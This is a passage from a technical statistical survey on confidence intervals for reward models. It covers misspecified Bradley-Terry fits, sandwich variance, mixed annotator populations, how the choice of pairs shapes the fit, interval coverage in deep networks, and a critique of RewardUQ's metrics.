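An interval estimates the value that the fit would approach with unlimited data. That value is the true reward difference if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but if the model is wrong, the five views no longer agree on what the interval describes. Win rates, including doubly robust ones, keep their meaning without a Bradley-Terry model, but fitted reward differences need a new interpretation.

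### White's theorem

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still has a limit when no parameter value reproduces the true distribution, and whether that limit has any meaning. It does have a limit, under general conditions that White traces to Berk and Huber. Let $g$ be the true distribution and $f_\theta$ the model. The estimate converges to the pseudo-true value $\theta^*$, which maximizes

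$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g] - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

Since the first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$, $\theta^*$ is the parameter closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, gets from there to a confidence interval by repeating the classical proof with $\theta^*$ in place of the true parameter. The expected gradient is zero at $\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ is a maximum. Expanding $\nabla\ell_n(\hat\theta)=0$ around it gives

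$$\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*) \approx H^{-1}\sqrt n\,\nabla\ell_n(\theta^*) \to N\big(0,\,H^{-1}JH^{-1}\big),$$

with $H$ and $J$ as in the classical proof but evaluated at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$ the sandwich variance, with $J$ as the filling. Both matrices can be estimated by averages over the data. Under the other classical conditions, including a fixed number of parameters, the resulting Wald intervals have correct coverage for $\theta^*$ in large samples.

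For a linear head one can see exactly when the correction matters. Let $q$ be the true preference probability for a pair with feature difference $z$, and $\sigma$ the probability under the best-fitting head. The gradient is $(t-\sigma)z$, where $t$ is 1 if the judge chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. Then $H=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)zz^\top]$, $J=\mathbb{E}[(t-\sigma)^2zz^\top]$, and a little algebra gives

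$$J-H=\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)\,zz^\top\big].$$

If the model is correct, $q=\sigma$ for every pair, so $J=H$ and the sandwich variance reduces to the inverse Fisher information. If the fit predicts 90% agreement but only 80% of judges agree, a comparison contributes $0.17\,zz^\top$ to $J$ but $0.09\,zz^\top$ to $H$, so the classical variance is too small. It is too large where judges agree more than the fit predicts.

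### Two mixed populations

Suppose every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but two groups of judges have different rewards. Each comparison of two fixed answers comes from a new judge.

In the first population, half the judges have a reward difference of 3 and half have −1, so the average is 1. The first group prefers the first answer 95.3% of the time and the second group 26.9% of the time, so the overall share is 61.1%. The fit converges to the log odds of that share, $\log(0.611/0.389)=0.45$.

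In the second population, 90% of judges have a difference of 0.5 and 10% have −8, for an average of −0.35. The first answer wins $0.9\times0.622+0.1\times0.0003=56.0\%$ of comparisons, so the fit converges to +0.24. More data therefore makes a nominal 95% interval less likely to contain the average. The interval contains −0.35 about 18% of the time with 100 comparisons and practically never with 1,000. With 10,000, it runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.28.

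The sandwich variance does not help here. With a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model can match any win rate, so $J=H$ and no test on these data would detect a problem. The error comes from interpreting the fitted parameter as the population's average reward. No algorithm could recover that average from these data, because a population in which everyone has a difference of 0.24 would produce the same choices. A model of annotator rationality could separate the groups only if recorded characteristics, such as age, showed which group each annotator belongs to.

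Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive the general pattern for a linear head with normally distributed feature differences. If judge $j$ has weights $w_j$, the fit converges to a multiple of the average of $c_jw_j$, where $c_j$ is the average variance of that judge's choices. Decisive judges have a small $c_j$, so a judge whose reward differences have a standard deviation of 5 has only about 1.8 times the influence of one whose differences have a standard deviation of 1. As $w_j$ grows, $c_j$ tends to zero but $c_jw_j$ does not, and the judge's influence levels off at about 1.9 times that of the judge with a standard deviation of 1. Aouad and colleagues incorrectly say that the influence of extremely decisive judges vanishes.

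They also measured the effect on simulated people by giving GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of 200 real people and asking for each person's preference probabilities on 43,834 pairs of answers. They fitted a utility to each simulated person, then drew choices from the whole group. With 200,000 choices, the usual fit's weights were still 63° away from the average weights, and it disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs. A loss that counts only wrong predictions reduced these figures to 41° and 8%. Much of the usual fit's error is therefore probably bias, although the experiment does not separate bias from sampling noise.

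Their alternative loss recovers the order of average utilities if individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. The first population satisfies this condition, but the second does not. In the second population, the alternative loss also ranks the first answer higher, because 56% of choices favour it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound what any method can achieve with one comparison per user. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the log odds that a user prefers one answer to another are five times the difference in utility. Then for every method there is a population in which the best answer's average utility is about 2.5 times what the method achieves.

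### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as group membership. The paper proves that if pairs are sampled uniformly and each answer's score can vary independently, the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to the other answers.

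The reason is visible in the score equations. At the best fit, the predicted and actual wins of each answer $a$ must agree:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b q_{ab}.$$

The right side is proportional to the Borda count of $a$. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher reward.

The Borda order agrees with the order of average utilities if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. The two orders can differ if a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The poorer students need that information badly, but the fitted model ranks it low, as in the second population above. The orders can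 differ even if a majority favours the answer with the higher average utility in every pair.

Their evidence from human labels comes from Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. The jailbreak rate below is the share of adversarial prompts on which the model scores a harmful answer above a safe one.

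| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model follows neither instruction consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also fitted a version that gives each answer a normal distribution of utilities instead of a single score. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data. These percentages depend on the assumption of a normal distribution, because comparisons alone do not identify how much of the variation is between answers and how much is within each answer's distribution.

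### The choice of pairs

The pseudo-true value also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose answers differ in one feature, and each population's weight on that feature equals its reward difference above. The table shows the fitted weight when every sampled pair differs in that feature by the stated amount.

| Feature difference | Weights 3 and −1 (average 1) | Weights 0.5 and −8 (average −0.35) |
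|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

When the answers being compared are very similar, all the probabilities are near one half, where the logistic curve is almost straight, so the fit nearly recovers the average. But each of these comparisons carries little information, so distinguishing a weight of −0.31 from zero would take about 16,000 of them.

When preferences are intransitive, the fitted ranking can depend on which pair is compared most often. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 70%. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other pairs, A's fitted reward is 0.34 above C's and 0.68 above B's. Oversampling B against C in the same way would put B first, and oversampling C against A would put C first.

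*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that direct preference optimization has the same dependence even with unlimited data, unless the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example in which the preference model is correct but the policy cannot represent the true reward. In that example, the relative numbers of comparisons determine whether training moves the policy in the right direction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the pooled reward as the product of an aggregation rule set jointly by the sampling scheme, label model and loss function.

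Paraphrases change the sample too. In the cycle with equal sampling, adding a reworded copy of B puts A first, because A now beats two of the other three options. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the regularized Bradley-Terry fit can change substantially when near-duplicates enter the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that language models routinely produce such duplicates, and describes a weighted loss that is robust to them.

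### Cycles, repeated labels and majority votes

It is much less clear how often human preferences over chatbot answers form cycles than what cycles would do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, but gives no rate. The recent measurements are of language models, which now label some preference data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked models to compare 50 US cities by population and fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry orderings to their choices. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed about one ordering, DeepSeek-R1 14B's three and Qwen 2.5 14B's four. These were factual questions, which differ from judgments about helpfulness.

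Counting cycles also requires a baseline, because noise alone can produce cycles. If every choice were a coin flip and each pair were compared once, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, therefore compares the observed number of cycles with the number in data simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The same test would work on human labels.

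Repeated labels from one annotator have correlated gradients, which changes $J$ but leaves the pseudo-true value the same if everyone supplies equally many labels. As with rankings, the remedy is to sum the gradients before computing $J$, this time by annotator. If every judge in the first population compared the same kind of pair 28 times (the PRISM average), the correct standard error would be 3.8 times the one for independent labels. Real annotators compare different pairs, so the factor should be smaller.

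*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many developers also collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This shifts the pseudo-true value even though nobody's preferences have changed. A single judge from the first population picks the first answer 61% of the time, but the majority of five such judges picks it 70% of the time, so the fitted difference rises from 0.45 to 0.85.

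### Whether the pseudo-true value is worth estimating

The pseudo-true value is easiest to justify for leaderboards. Chatbot Arena reweights its votes, so its target does not depend on how often the site shows each pair of models. The result is a Borda ranking of a known list of models, which is a good description of the votes. A reward model has no comparable list, because nobody can enumerate all possible answers or say how much each should count.

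Sun and colleagues offer a different defence, that a developer who uses the reward to pick the best of several answers needs only the correct order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. They call this property order consistency and show that both the Bradley-Terry model and ordinary classifiers can achieve it. The estimate for the first population meets this standard, since 0.45 and 1 have the same sign.

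However, order consistency requires a true order, which the premises of Sun and colleagues guarantee. In the second population, the order depends on the goal. The estimate of +0.24 has the right sign for the majority's choice but the wrong sign for average reward. Average reward is not automatically the better goal, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer should choose between these goals deliberately rather than accept the one implied by the usual loss.

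Knowing only the order of the rewards is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta/b}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. With $b=0.1$, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, while a difference of 0.45 multiplies them by only 90. If only the order matters, the width of a confidence interval for $\Delta$ matters only because it affects whether the interval contains zero.

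David Freedman made the general objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). If the model is nearly correct, so are the classical standard errors. If it is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance estimate, but the parameter is probably meaningless except as a descriptive statistic. This seems right for most uses of a reward model, because developers usually want to know what people would prefer among the next model's answers rather than which reward best summarizes the pairs they happened to collect.

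### The sandwich with many parameters

White's theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters. When the dimension ratio is not small, the sandwich has the same problem as the residual bootstrap, because the estimate of $J$ is built from squared residuals, which are too small. In linear regression with equally influential observations and constant noise, the uncorrected variance is too small by the same factor, $1-\kappa$. At a ratio of 0.2, this lowers the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 92%. Logistic regression adds inflation, which shifts the centre of the interval away from the pseudo-true value. The high-dimensional formulas correct for this only if the logistic model is right.

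Summing gradients by annotator makes the problem worse. PRISM has 1,500 annotators, so the estimate of $J$ has rank at most 1,500, but the head has 2,048 weights. The estimated standard error would therefore be exactly zero for some reward differences. *Small-sample adjustments to the sandwich estimate of variance* (Hardin) addresses the general problem that the proven properties of these variance estimates are only asymptotic.

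The problem is worse for a network that fits all its labels. For the 100 judges who unanimously prefer the first answer, the sandwich standard error at a reward difference $\Delta$ is $1/(10\,\sigma(\Delta))$, which is about 0.1 whether training stops at $\Delta = 3$ or $\Delta = 10$. The interval is 2.8 to 3.2 in the first case and 9.8 to 10.2 in the second. The classical interval at 10 was extremely wide, but its width was at least a sign that something was wrong.

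### Data that would separate misspecification from noise

Some checks for misspecification need no new labels. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* recommends treating a gap between sandwich and classical standard errors as a sign of misspecification, and provides a formal test based on this gap. A developer can also fit one head to pairs of similar answers and another to pairs of very different ones. If the model is correct, the two heads differ only by sampling noise, but in the second population above they differ even in sign. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, derives specification tests for likelihoods that, like a reward model's, take the sampled pairs as given. Both checks require a small dimension ratio, for the reasons above.

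To measure how much misspecification matters, one would ask 100 people to judge each of several hundred held-out pairs. One would then estimate the squared error of each prediction by taking the squared gap between the observed win rate $\hat q$ and the predicted probability, and subtracting $\hat q(1-\hat q)/99$ to correct for noise in the votes. Comparing the average error of a reward model trained on half the data with that of one trained on all of it would separate the two sources of error, because sampling variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ when the dimension ratio is small, while the error from misspecification stays the same. If doubling the data reduces the average squared error from 0.010 to 0.007, then sampling noise accounts for 0.003 of the remaining 0.007 and misspecification for 0.004. For a full network, the 0.004 would also include any bias from early stopping.

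The win rate on a single pair cannot show whether the population is mixed, so some people would have to judge several similar pairs. In the second population, about 10 of 100 people would reject the first kind of answer in all ten comparisons, whereas the expected number would be 0.03 if everyone shared a reward difference of 0.24. Response times could provide similar information at lower cost. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines them with choices in a psychological model in which stronger preferences lead to faster decisions, though it assumes that all labelers are equally cautious before they answer.

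## How often intervals from deep networks contain the truth

Even after a developer has decided what value an interval should describe, the interval may contain that value less often than its nominal rate. Experimenters can measure how often it does, called its coverage, when they know the true value. Published experiments on neural networks report coverage from 0 to 100% for nominal 90% or 95% intervals, partly because they count different things.

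### Function values, outcomes and calibrated probabilities

Suppose a network estimates a function $f$ from outcomes $Y=f(x)+\text{noise}$. A confidence interval should contain $f(x)$, while a prediction interval should contain a new outcome $Y$ and so must also allow for the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the network's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.39 and the 95% prediction interval is ±2.0. The confidence interval would contain only about 30% of new outcomes, and the prediction interval would almost always contain $f(x)$. For a reward model, $f(x)$ is a reward difference and $Y$ is a judge's choice or rating.

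A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its intervals miss the true values. Suppose the true preference probability is 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the other half, and the model predicts 70% for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its reward difference is 0.85 for every pair, while the true differences are 2.20 and 0. An interval of 0.85 ± 0.5 would contain neither. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that earlier studies found the forecasts of ensembles well calibrated, even on unfamiliar data, but the ensembles' intervals could still miss most true function values.

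Studies also differ in how they measure coverage. Classical coverage is the share of repeated training sets for which the interval at a fixed input contains the truth. Many studies of neural networks instead train once and report the share of test inputs whose intervals contain the truth. This share can be 95% even if the method's intervals miss the truth at the same 5% of inputs with every training set.

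### The first large study

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured how often nominal 95% prediction intervals contain new outcomes. They used nine standard regression datasets, including house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, and averaged the results over 20 train-test splits. They chose each network's settings for accuracy rather than interval quality, as practitioners usually do.

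The ensemble interval ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the predictions from 40 trained networks. The dropout interval used the same quantiles of 200 predictions, each made with randomly chosen units switched off. Stochastic variational inference learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value, which gives an approximate variance for every prediction. The comparison also included versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the last layer, with linear regression and Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for smooth functions, as baselines. The table averages the results over the nine datasets and gives widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

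| Method | Average coverage | Range over datasets | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 90–96% | 2.23 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89–100% | 1.86 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 91–98% | 1.55 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 96% | 86–99% | 1.29 |
| Ensemble | 63% | 39–92% | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 60% | 36–92% | 0.81 |
| Dropout, last layer | 18% | 9–27% | 0.19 |

The ensemble intervals are quantiles of 40 predictions and don't allow for noise in the outcome, which may explain why they contain so few new outcomes. On data about a power plant's output, they were 0.25 wide and contained 40% of new outcomes. The Gaussian process intervals were 0.98 wide and contained 96%, which suggests noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With that much noise, an interval 0.25 wide would contain only about 38% of new outcomes even if its centre were exactly the true function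 value. The experiment therefore shows that the spread of an ensemble is a poor prediction interval, but not whether it is a good confidence interval.

For classification, Kompa and colleagues used existing predictions on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (a thousand kinds). They built each 95% prediction set by adding labels, most probable first, until the probabilities summed to at least 95%. They compared coverage on ordinary test images with coverage on shifted ones. The shifts included rotations of 15 to 180 degrees for MNIST, and 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average number of labels in the set is in brackets.

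| Data and shift | Method | Ordinary images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | Single network | 99.7% (1.0) | 47% (1.7) |
| | Ensemble | 99.8% (1.0) | 52% (2.1) |
| | Variational inference | 99.97% (1.5) | 71% (4.9) |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Single network | 96% (1.3) | 82% (1.8) |
| | Ensemble | 99% (1.5) | 91% (2.4) |
| | Variational inference | 98% (1.6) | 88% (2.2) |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Single network | 95% (11) | 85% (81) |
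| | Ensemble | 97% (13) | 92% (105) |

The prediction sets grow when the images change, so the networks detect some of the shift, but not enough to keep coverage at 95%. High coverage on ordinary images largely reflects the accuracy of the most probable label, so it is limited evidence that the sets capture uncertainty well. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and variational inference did best on MNIST.

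### One method, 0% and 92% coverage

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) constructs prediction intervals from the errors a network makes on examples left out of its training. Let $\hat\theta_{-i}$ be the weights after training without example $i$, and $R_i=|y_i-f(x_i;\hat\theta_{-i})|$ the error on that example. For a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$, the interval at a new input $x$ runs from the $\alpha$ quantile of the values $f(x;\hat\theta_{-i})-R_i$ to the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the values $f(x;\hat\theta_{-i})+R_i$. Its width therefore depends on both the typical error and how much the prediction at $x$ changes when a single example is left out of training.

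Leaving out each example in turn would require $n$ training runs. The method avoids these runs by using influence functions, which approximate how the weights would change without a given example from the gradients and curvature of the loss. If the approximation is exact, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage.

In practice, coverage was higher than guaranteed. In simulations with 100 training examples from a cubic function plus noise, the intervals reached their target coverage at every noise level tested. On four real datasets, intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes contained 94 to 99.8% of them, while those from deep ensembles contained 0 to 24%.

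The 0% was for a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls. Kompa and colleagues report 92% for ensembles on yacht-hull data, though their intervals were nominally 95%. Dropout had 100% coverage in Alaa and van der Schaar's experiment but 39% in Kompa and colleagues'. Poor fit explains some of this, since the ensemble with 0% coverage had a mean squared error twelve times that of the network behind the jackknife. Coverage evidently depends on the whole training procedure, so a developer cannot assume that a figure for one ensemble will hold for another.

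More recent work reports similar results. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) predicts how sand responds to loading. On one of its datasets, nominal 95% intervals from single networks in an ensemble had a median coverage of 51% over five retrained configurations, ranging from 1% to 98%. Pooling the networks gave 96% coverage. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods by the coverage and width of their prediction intervals, among other measures, and concludes that the rankings are unstable.

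The jackknife would be hard to apply to reward models. The computation it needs grows with the number of weights times the number of examples, and Alaa and van der Schaar limit it to fairly small networks. It also assumes that the loss has positive curvature in every direction, which is not true of singular models. Most importantly, like conformal prediction, it needs observed errors, which are unavailable when the reward is latent.

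### Intervals for the function itself

*Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (Ben Arie and Gorfine, 2024) constructs intervals for a patient's survival curve, the probability of still being alive at each future time. A network estimates the curve from the patient's characteristics. The true curve, like a true reward, is never observed.

They start from a flaw in the ordinary bootstrap for neural networks. Let $v_1$ be the variance of the estimate that comes from the data, $v_2$ the variance from random starting weights and batches, and $v_{12}$ their covariance. A single trained network has variance $v_1+v_2+2v_{12}$. The bootstrap measures how far refitted networks lie from the original one, and both have their own training randomness, so it gives

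$$v_1+2v_2+2v_{12}.$$

If $v_1=v_2$ and the covariance is zero, the bootstrap standard deviation is 22% too large, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth about 98% of the time. The remedy is to train 100 networks on the original data, average them, and measure the bootstrap spread around this average.

Ben Arie and Gorfine simulate data from five known survival models, with 1,000 to 10,000 observations. For each configuration, they draw 100 training sets and count how often the band contains the entire true curve for each of 1,000 test patients. The ordinary bootstrap bands contain the true curve too often throughout, and the corrected bands come reasonably close to their nominal coverage. One configuration requires 30,000 training runs because each training set needs 100 networks for the average and 200 for the bootstrap.

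The method assumes that bias is much smaller than variance. Ben Arie and Gorfine chose their network partly for this reason, since a leading alternative often had substantial bias, and one of the five survival models required six layers. Bias may not be this small in a reward model trained for only one pass over its data.

The experiment closest to reward modelling is by Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*. They train networks with the logistic likelihood, so the estimated function is a log odds, as a reward difference is. The true log odds depend on three of ten inputs, rising linearly with the first and including smaller, curved contributions from the second and third.

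The experiment fixes 80 test points, draws 300 new training sets, and averages coverage over the points. The proposed method trains 1,400 networks on random subsets of the data, each with about 360 observations when there are 700 in total, and averages their predictions. It estimates the variance of this average from how strongly the predictions vary with whether each observation is in the subset, then corrects for the finite number of networks. HulC, a competing method, uses the range of estimates from separate batches of data as its interval. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their average length on the probability scale in brackets.

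| Method | 400 observations | 700 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling (Meng and Li) | 94.6% (0.39) | 92.9% (0.26) |
| Ensemble | 95.5% (0.59) | 96.8% (0.41) |
| Bootstrap | 95.4% (0.57) | 96.7% (0.40) |
| HulC | 94.8% (0.71) | 94.9% (0.67) |
| Bayesian network | 97.8% (0.68) | 65.7% (0.31) |

Here an ensemble's intervals cover the function value well, so the low coverage of ensembles for new outcomes does not extend to function values. The networks have about 9,700 weights, or 14 per observation in the larger sample, so the result is more relevant to reward models than one from a small regression. But the function is simple, the inputs are independent, and even the shortest intervals for the probability are 26 percentage points wide.

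The failures in this experiment come mainly from bias. The Bayesian network's log odds varied by only 0.11 between training sets, but their average absolute error was 0.55. With a narrower, deeper network, the coverage of Meng and Li's own intervals fell to 90–91%, although the standard errors were still accurate. With 700 observations, the estimates were too high by about half a standard error on average, so the intervals were centred too high.

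Coverage can also vary greatly from one input to another. *Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates new outcomes from a diffusion model (a type of generative network) and refits the model 200 times. For two known functions of five variables, 94.8% and 94.5% of the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. These percentages are calculated across 2,500 test inputs for one fitted model, so they don't show whether the intervals at some inputs would miss the true value every time the experiment was repeated. The paper's coverage theorem applies to a fixed input, but it assumes that the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of the error at the right scale, which is the hard part.

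*Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) studies networks that have random hidden weights and fit only the output layer. Bootstrap intervals do comparatively well for a simple function. For a function with a sharp peak, coverage near the peak sometimes falls below 50% with rectified linear hidden units (zero for negative inputs, linear for positive ones). Coverage is better with smoother hidden units. If a small change in wording abruptly changes people's preferences, the reward has a similarly steep region, and average coverage over answers could hide poor coverage there.

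Intervals for low-dimensional targets have contained the truth more reliably. Yan and colleagues tested their theorem for short coefficient vectors with sample sizes from 500 to 2,000. Nominal 95% intervals for the two coefficients contained the true values 93–97% of the time in classification and 94–99% in regression, even though the network had more weights than observations. This supports the second view's focus on averages and coefficients rather than individual rewards.

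### RewardUQ and its results

*RewardUQ* comes closest to a systematic test on reward models themselves. It compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty $u(x,y)$ to a reward $r(x,y)$:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head.
- A model trained by direct preference optimization, with 20 random dropout masks before its output layer.
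- A Bayesian linear head on frozen features.

The first three use the standard deviation of the members' rewards as $u$. The starting models are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and finished reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The adapter ensemble and the dropout method use only models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The training sets contain about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The test set is RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs in which the preferred answer is known.

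The reward interval is $r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a multiplier. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the confident ones among them. The methods are ranked by

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

The Bayesian head scores highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beats it on the smallest dataset. The starting model matters most. When methods with frozen features start from a general language model, they do worse than the two methods that adapt the model, but they improve markedly when they start from a Skywork reward model. Larger models bring diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

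This score is not a substitute for coverage. A model that makes 800 correct and 200 wrong predictions, and is confident about half of the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, scores 0.37. With the same predictions, intervals of zero width would score higher, at 0.40, because they make every prediction confident, even though they never contain the truth.

### Bound calibration errors below 0.01

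*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of its bounds. The upper bound on a preference probability is the logistic function of the first answer's highest plausible reward minus the second answer's lowest. The paper sorts the test pairs into bins by their upper bound. With $P_m$ for the share of pairs in bin $m$ where the first answer is the preferred one, $\bar p_m$ for the average upper bound and $n_m$ for the number of pairs, the error is

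$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max(P_m-\bar p_m,\,0).$$

Each pair enters in both orders, so the lower bounds have the same error as the upper bounds. For the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on the smallest dataset, all four methods have errors below 0.01. Across all settings the error is typically below 0.04, but it rises sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters.

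The error formula penalizes only bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every pair has a perfect score. A developer can always lower the error by choosing a $\beta$ that widens the bounds. The paper uses $\beta=2$ for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and $\beta=0.5$ for the Bayesian head. Neither value corresponds to a stated coverage level such as 95%, and an error below 0.01 does not mean that the intervals contain the truth 99% of the time.

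Intervals that never contain the truth can also have a low error, because the formula compares averages within a bin. In the example with true probabilities of 90% and 50%, an interval from 65% to 75% for every pair has zero error and zero coverage. Even zero-width intervals can pass. Their bound error is half the ordinary calibration error, because every overestimate for a pair is an underestimate for the same pair in reverse order. If a model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, its zero-width intervals would have a bound error of 0.01.

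The researchers also selected settings in a way that favoured low bound errors. Before ranking the candidates, they discarded any with a bound error above 0.01 on validation data. This filter makes the low final error less surprising, but does not guarantee it, because they measured the final error on a different dataset, RewardBench.

### The missing weights in the Bayesian head

The Bayesian linear head resembles the frozen-feature theory, but its variance omits a factor. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$, the curvature of the negative log posterior is

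$$H=\sum_i \sigma(\Delta_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the fitted reward difference for pair $i$. *RewardUQ* drops the logistic weights $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and uses

$$\tilde H=\sum_i z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

This is because the weights change whenever the head changes, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons would have to recompute the entire sum.

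The weights are at most one quarter so, apart from the prior, $\tilde H$ is at least four times $H$ in every direction. This makes the variance at most a quarter of the classical one, and the standard deviation at most half. The standard deviation is exactly half only if all fitted reward differences are zero, and would be about a fifth if they were all 3 or −3. In directions where the comparisons carry no information, only the prior matters, and both formulas give a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\lambda$, or 10 for $\lambda=0.01$.

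With a multiplier of $\beta=0.5$, the interval extends at most a quarter of a classical standard error on each side. If the classical theory were correct and the prior negligible, it would contain the true reward at most 20% of the time. A 95% interval would require a multiplier of at least 3.92.

For a reward difference, the preference bounds add the half-widths of the two answers' intervals and ignore the correlation between the estimated rewards. If the two standard errors were equal, the resulting interval would contain the true difference at most 28% of the time with no correlation and at most 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.9. The Bayesian head can still rank pairs well by uncertainty, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor does not change their order.

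### An experiment on the true reward

None of these studies measures coverage of the true reward for a fully trained reward model, and there may be no published study that does. Liu and colleagues measured it only for a linear reward with three known features. For a full network, one could extend the retraining experiment that would test for a classical limit, and count coverage at each test point as Meng and Li do:

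1. Choose an existing reward model from a different model family and treat its reward differences as the truth.
2. Fix 1,000 test pairs. Include pairs with equal true rewards and pairs unlike those in the training data.
3. Draw 50,000 fresh pairs of answers to new prompts, and choose the winners at random from the true preference probabilities.
4. Train the reward model under test with a new random seed and the usual stopping rule, and compute a 95% interval for the reward difference of every test pair.
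5. Repeat the third and fourth steps 200 times, and count for each test pair how many of its 200 intervals contain the true difference.

Using a different model family makes shared biases less likely than in Gleave and Irving's test. Redrawing the answers as well as the labels accounts for uncertainty about which answers enter the dataset.

With 200 repetitions, the estimated coverage of a single pair has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If every interval were valid, nearly all pairs would have estimated coverage between 92% and 98%, so a group of pairs at 70% would stand out even if the overall average were 95%. For each pair, comparing the average estimate with the truth reveals bias, and comparing the average reported standard error with the actual spread of the 200 estimates reveals whether the intervals have the wrong width.

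An ensemble of eight models needs 1,600 training runs, and a bootstrap with 200 refits needs 40,000, so one would begin with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters. The design also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. To relax that assumption, a second version could draw each judge's choices from one of two different rewards, with the log odds of the overall win rate as the target.

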